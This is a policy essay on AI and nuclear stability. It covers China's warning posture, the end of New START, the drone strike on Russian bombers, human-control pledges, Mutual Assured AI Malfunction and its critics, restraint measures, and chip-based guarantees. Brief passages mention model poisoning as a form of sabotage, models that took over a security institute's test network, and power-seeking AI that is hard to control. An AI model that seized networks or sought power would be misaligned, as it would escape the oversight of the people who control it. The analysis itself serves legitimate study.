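China also appears to be moving toward launch on warning, a posture it calls "early warning counterstrike." *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) concludes that China is probably adopting it to make its forces more ready and survivable, while keeping its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In a 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. The account of the exercise does not say whether the unit had a nuclear role.

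The Pentagon reports that China's warning satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. If the missile takes half an hour to arrive, Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes left. If a nearby submarine fired a missile that arrived in ten minutes, they would have about six, and Pimpale thinks leaders would need 15. China's silo fields are far inland, which should make such a short flight difficult.

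Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have deployed at most 34 warheads with operational forces and that it keeps the great majority in storage. Kristensen and colleagues caution that China's new sensors and silos do not prove a more aggressive posture, since the United States and Russia have had similar systems for decades. Corruption may be one reason China keeps so many warheads in storage. American intelligence found that some silo lids did not work properly, and in 2023 China replaced the top two officers of its missile force with men from the navy and air force. Leaders who distrust their missile officers may be reluctant to give them armed missiles in peacetime.

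China is a mixed case for Horowitz's hypothesis. Its leaders seem to have doubted their ability to retaliate, but there is no public sign that they have automated launch decisions. Instead, they bought more missiles and better warning systems, which a country with China's resources can afford. If the larger force makes them more confident, they will have less reason to automate. A poorer state with the same doubts would have fewer alternatives to automation.

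### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries made no formal agreement. Perry World House identifies two main obstacles to an extension: Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small now that China's is growing.

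That concern makes more sense as a problem of targeting than as fear for the survival of American forces, since a Chinese force of 1,000 warheads would not threaten American submarines at sea. American strategy aims to hold an enemy's nuclear forces at risk, and aiming two warheads at each of China's 320 new silos would take 640, about two-fifths of what the treaty allowed. If the United States wanted only to be able to retaliate, it would not need to respond to the silos. China built them largely because it feared an American strike on its nuclear forces, and they then gave American planners a reason to want more weapons for such a strike. This is a security dilemma between two states that could already destroy each other's cities.

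The treaty's end also reduced the information available about the two countries' deployed forces. Kristensen and Korda had used the treaty's declarations to estimate those forces and now have to rely on other evidence. Governments still have their own satellites but have lost the treaty's data exchanges and inspection rights, which Russia had already suspended in 2023. With less reliable information, each side is more likely to plan for the worst.

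### The attack on Russia's bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia in trucks. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, or about a third of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. If 41 aircraft were about a third of the fleet, ten would be roughly 8 percent.

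Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that could disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but it did not do so after Ukraine's drone attack on its bomber bases. Russian negotiators met Ukrainian ones in Istanbul the next day, Putin told President Trump that he would have to retaliate, and later that week Russia fired more than 400 drones and missiles at Ukrainian cities. It also moved some of its bombers to more distant bases.

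This restraint suggests that Russian leaders trusted the rest of their nuclear force. The attack did not touch their silos, mobile missiles or submarines, which carry most of the warheads that Russia could fire at short notice. Restraint was fairly easy in this case, however, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think a nuclear first strike would follow. Russia had also been using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made the bombers an ordinary military target. The same attack by the United States during a crisis would have been far more alarming.

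AI played a small part in the attack. Ukraine's security service said that software could guide a drone that lost contact with its operator. But finding the bombers took no new technology, because they were parked in the open at known bases, as were the bombers Wohlstetter studied in the 1950s. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can find hidden missiles or submarines. But it shows that a state can damage part of a nuclear force with cheap conventional weapons, which an attacker might be more willing to use because they do not break the nuclear taboo.

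India had done something similar a month earlier. Kristensen and Korda report that its conventional strikes in May 2025 hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions, and that both countries took deliberate steps to avoid a nuclear crisis. Many states now have aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. When these are attacked, the victim may be unable to tell whether the attacker wants to win a conventional battle or weaken the victim's ability to retaliate.

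### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, describes the agreement as nonbinding but encouraging. Shanahan also notes that a draft of an American declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear use, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

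Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control," as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

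Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 statement because it applies to all major military operations. It is also weaker, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds is "involved" but may not be in control. The Arms Control Association argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to account.

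These promises are weak evidence of how confident a state is in its ability to retaliate. Horowitz expects states that doubt this ability to be less willing to give up automatic launch. China made the promise anyway, but it risked little by doing so, since no outsider can inspect the software in another country's command network. Russia has made no comparable pledge, as one would expect under this hypothesis from the country that built Perimetr and Poseidon. The promises could still be useful if governments kept them, because they would rule out the kind of automated threat that made some British politicians in the survey less willing to use force.

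Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear launches do not limit how the United States or China uses AI to find the other's nuclear forces. Shanahan considers this one of the most destabilizing uses of AI. Each country could keep a person in charge of every launch while training software to track the other's missile submarines. A president with six minutes to decide would still be in control, but would face the pressure that secure nuclear forces are supposed to remove.

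Limits on sensing would be much harder to write than limits on launch decisions because the satellites and underwater sensors that might find nuclear forces also support conventional operations. Shanahan notes that AI could also help verify arms-control treaties by tracking weapons more consistently. Washington and Beijing have a channel for warning each other about AI threats, which Bessent helped set up, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention submarines, mobile missiles or the sensors that could find them.

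## Proposals to extend mutual vulnerability to the AI race

Some strategists want the major powers to keep each other's AI projects vulnerable, much as MAD keeps their cities vulnerable. Their argument by analogy holds only if competition over AI shares the features that make MAD stable, especially each side's ability to retaliate after the other has moved first. Other proposals would leave a rival's AI projects alone and try to reassure it.

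### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They were concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument has four steps:

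1. A state that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control. If it does, it could dominate them. If it does not, the system could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals that fear for their survival have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they have the means to do so.
3. The state building the system knows this, so it expects a bid for dominance to fail and to provoke an attack.
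4. It therefore holds back, and its rivals hold back for the same reason.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that the great powers were already close to this situation but that keeping it stable would take care. They wanted states to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, to build data centers far from cities and to make them more transparent.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning (corrupting a model so that it misbehaves) to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. It cites as precedents Allied sabotage of the German nuclear program in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's program, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's.

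These cases show that governments will sabotage a weapons program they fear, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone. All three programs continued after the attacks, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The vulnerability was also one-sided, because none of the three targets could do comparable damage to the attacker's program. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

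### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is vulnerable | Cities and their populations | Data centers, power supplies and training runs |
| How the threat works | Retaliation after an attack | Prevention before the rival succeeds |
| Whether the threat survives the opponent's first move | Yes, if both sides have second-strike capability | Probably not, if the rival's AI already gives it dominance |
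| How a state notices a violation | Sensors detect missiles, and explosions confirm an attack | Intelligence agencies judge how capable a system is and what it is for |
| What a mistake could cause | Nuclear war | An attack on a harmless project, or a failure to stop a dangerous one |

MAIM has an advantage over MAD in that its threat is easier to believe. Amadae argued that a rational leader would not carry out MAD's threat of retaliation, because by then it would be pointless, whereas sabotaging an unfinished AI project still serves a purpose. A mistaken attack on a data center would also do far less direct harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, and the victim could rebuild.

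The disadvantage is that the threat of sabotage works only for a limited time. A state with submarines at sea can wait to see whether it is under attack, but under MAIM, a state that waits too long may face a rival whose AI can block any sabotage. MAIM therefore tries to stop the race before a second strike would matter, rather than supplying the second strike that Tan found missing from the AI race.

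Invented numbers can show how this affects a government's choice. Suppose the government thinks a rival's project has a 20 percent chance of giving the rival dominance, which would be a loss of 100. Sabotage brings a loss of 10, including the risk of escalation, and now has an 80 percent chance of working. Compared with doing nothing, sabotage today is worth 6 on average. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the project is dangerous and need sabotage it only if so. Waiting is worth 14 if sabotage is still as likely to work by then, but only 4 if better security has cut the chance of success to 30 percent. In the second case, the government does better to sabotage the project now, even though it is probably harmless.

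Protecting a data center under MAIM is thus like protecting a city under MAD, because it weakens the threat meant to restrain its owner. A company that improves its security against criminals could alarm a foreign government without meaning to. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a training run for a commercial product from a bid for dominance. These conditions are closer to the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds, where striking first is an advantage and defensive preparations look offensive, than to his safest. Openness about data centers would make defensive preparations easier to recognize, but it would not reduce the advantage of striking first and might even increase it, since inspectors would also learn where to attack.

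### Criticisms and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford notes that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI has no equivalent event because systems improve through many small steps, and rival states could reasonably disagree about which step went too far.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, points to a related assumption, that there is some level of AI progress that other states can detect and at which stopping a project would prevent smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on the same assumption in 2023 when he proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. But the members of a moratorium could agree on the red line beforehand, whereas under MAIM each state may draw its own.

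The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that sabotage could hold AI back for long. Destroying a data center does not destroy better algorithms or chip designs, which reduce the computing power a given system needs. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. It could then fit into a much smaller building or be spread over several sites, so a saboteur would have far more places to watch.

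They also worry about what happens if cyberattacks stop working. Large AI projects will probably improve their security and could use AI to find and fix their own flaws. If covert sabotage became impossible, only missile strikes would be left, and a state might fire on a data center because it wrongly believed that a secret project was inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cyberattacks are already a weak tool, since very few have done severe damage, even in wars between states that are good at them. That evidence predates the models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's test network in 2026. Such models could help both saboteurs and defenders.

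MAIM also works only if leaders already believe in it. A government that doesn't expect sabotage will not hold back, and its rival then has to carry out the threat. Deterrence could also encourage states to train AI that seeks power over their adversaries, and such AI might be harder to control, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that states would probably do this anyway. They do not reject deterrence, which could slow a race for a while and leave more time for safety research, and they cannot say whether MAIM or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

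Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that superpowers would be tempted to sabotage each other with or without their proposal. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They therefore see the practical choice as between sabotage without any shared understanding and sabotage within a framework that makes it more predictable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had also presented missile strikes as a last resort.

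This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM is dangerous, because the alternative may be worse, but it does not show that MAIM would be stable. As with MAD, much depends on whether MAIM is a condition or a policy. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes it first as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop each other's projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on power supplies. If the forecast is right, governments have to manage the danger whether or not they like the policy. But the attacks could happen without leading to the restraint that is supposed to follow.

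### How an AI race could weaken nuclear deterrence

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing toward artificial general intelligence could itself damage MAD. Swarms of autonomous weapons might attack command networks without clearly crossing the line into nuclear war. AI might locate submarines and missiles, or merely seem able to. Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to correct errors or call each other. A state might also start a preventive war just because it expected its rival to win the race.

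A race would make each of these worse, since governments would put less effort into reducing risks and have less time to negotiate. The technical evidence indicates that the threat to submarines in the open ocean is less immediate than this account suggests. Preventive war, however, requires only that a government believe it is about to lose its security.

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived partly because new weapons arrived slowly. If the United States had had a fully developed long-range missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could protect itself. AI could produce a jump of that size by automating military research.

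Even so, the essay's author doubts that a leading state could be certain enough of success to attack China, and expects nuclear weapons to give weaker states time instead. China has its own AI industry and could use the time to protect its forces. Russia has little AI, so its economy and conventional forces might become obsolete while its arsenal stayed intact. The leading state could then make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. The author concedes that nobody can predict which demand a desperate government would refuse.

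A state whose nuclear forces can survive does not have to stop a rival's AI project at the first sign of danger, because it could still protect itself if the project succeeded. Anything that makes those forces look vulnerable shortens the time it can safely wait. MAIM would therefore become less stable as AI undermined MAD.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is not in any state's interest. They value mutual restraint at 3 for each side and a race between both sides at 1. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Supporters of racing would give a state that races alone more than 3, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give it exactly 3, because they doubt that being first would bring complete dominance. A rival could steal the model, for instance, and they rate most AI companies' security at level two or three out of five.

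They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with these values. But racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with even the slightest doubt about its rival would do better to race. For their argument to work, something must therefore make racing alone less attractive. If the threat of sabotage reduced the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, a state would do better to hold back as long as it thought its rival was less than 50 percent likely to race.

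### Promising not to use a lead

A state could reassure rivals about its own AI project instead of threatening theirs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, an act the paper calls "trampling." The aim is to give adversaries less reason to start a preventive war against the United States.

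Such a promise has to remain believable after the balance of power has changed. Suppose that overriding its rivals' interests would be worth 100 to an aggressive government, and that breaking a public promise would reduce that gain by 20 through lost reputation. The government would still gain 80, so it would make the promise and break it later. The penalty would have to be at least 100 to deter it. Spending money now to look peaceful does not help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a war until it is dominant. The promise also has to bind future leaders, who may want different things.

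Patell and Guest look for measures that would raise the penalty or make trampling impossible. The table lists what a rival would need to be able to check.

| Measure | What a rival would have to verify |
|---|---|
| A law giving Congress more control over first strikes | That it covers covert action and brief attacks without troops, and that presidents would obey it |
| AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | That every known system refuses, that nobody has retrained it, and that no secret system exists |
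| American AI chips that stay in another country as a hostage | That the host could destroy them before the United States took them back, and that the loss would outweigh the gain |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | That nobody can remove the restriction or fool the sensors, and that the rest of the arsenal is too weak for a first strike |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | That the trigger works, and that the United States is not building replacements without it |

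The law would be the easiest to check, since anyone can read it, but also the easiest to evade or repeal. The hostage chips are more promising because the United States could keep using them remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. But they would be less valuable as hostages if AI made the United States so rich that it could easily replace them.

Automatic penalties have a rough precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. That process gave diplomats time to deal with a mistaken accusation, but a system that instantly disabled American data centers would not, and an enemy might forge evidence of a first strike to set it off. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself over a particular country, would be harder to manipulate because it depends only on the missile's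 location.

Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain dominance and want to use it. Real governments are less certain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use that dominance against others. The overall risk is 12.5 percent. If American restraint halves only the last figure, the risk falls to about 6 percent, which might be enough to prevent a war if the rival would start one at 10 percent.

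### Guarantees built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed secure processor that would accompany each AI chip. The processor could make promises about AI easier to check by proving to outsiders what the chip had computed. It could also block computations that broke an agreed rule.

States could use these processors to preserve the balance of power. They could cap the computing power used to train a model, share leading models with rivals, or give each bloc the ability to disable much of the other's AI hardware by refusing to renew its license. Aarne and Petrie compare this mutual veto to a less explosive version of MAIM. It would avoid many of MAIM's problems, since a state could stop a project without bombs or malware and restart it later. But a rival could also use the veto at the start of an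 ordinary war. Armies that depended on AI would have a vulnerability like the one in Schneider and colleagues' wargame, and would probably keep some chips outside the system.

The alternative is a sovereignty guarantee, in which a state may take the lead in AI but promises not to develop anything that would undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Missile defense would be the easiest part to verify, because the systems are large and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent. Ruling out technology that nobody has yet imagined would be harder, because inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might become possible if AI on verifiable chips did most of the research, though it would still be very intrusive.

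The leading and lagging states would probably want different guarantees. The leader would prefer to keep its lead and promise not to misuse it, while the lagging state would prefer limits on the lead itself. It would want those limits early, while it still had the economic and military strength to bargain. If it instead accepted a promise to respect its sovereignty and the leader later broke that promise, the lagging state might be too weak to respond.

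Either guarantee depends on chips that both sides trust. The two blocs could design the security processor together, or each could supply its own and have the chip shut down if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would watch the factories and test random samples. If they tested one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, and would almost certainly find one if there were 10,000. If there were only one, their chance of finding it would be 0.1 percent, and Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to extract a powerful model. Sampling would therefore work much better against a secret training program than against model theft.

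Inspectors would also have to register chip factories and track large stocks of chips that lack the processor, because a state could use those chips to train a model in secret. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so it may not be ready when states first need it.

### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear strategy or arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. These works repeatedly mention the same differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is largely software, which outsiders find hard to detect, and private companies have led its development. Governments also have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to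 the reaction to Hiroshima.

Several of these differences count against MAIM. A state can leave its cities exposed to nuclear attack without losing anything in peacetime, but leaving data centers vulnerable would put hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses at risk of sabotage. The usual comparisons between AI chips and uranium also do not hold very well. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can use it without repeating the training, and bombing the data center that trained it does not affect copies elsewhere.

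The history of arms control also complicates the proposals for reassurance. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A sovereignty guarantee that leaves one country permanently ahead in AI could meet the same suspicion.

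Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy. She argues that its uses go beyond copying nuclear policies, which critics often assume is its purpose. Researchers also use it to describe strategic problems precisely, to learn what will not work and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. None of these other uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and a difference between them can be a useful finding. She gives MAIM as an example of a nuclear concept that researchers have adapted for AI. Her defense applies to MAIM as a description of the rivalry, but not to the prediction that mutual sabotage will keep the peace. That prediction requires a threat that remains after the other side has moved, as in nuclear deterrence, and MAIM lacks one.
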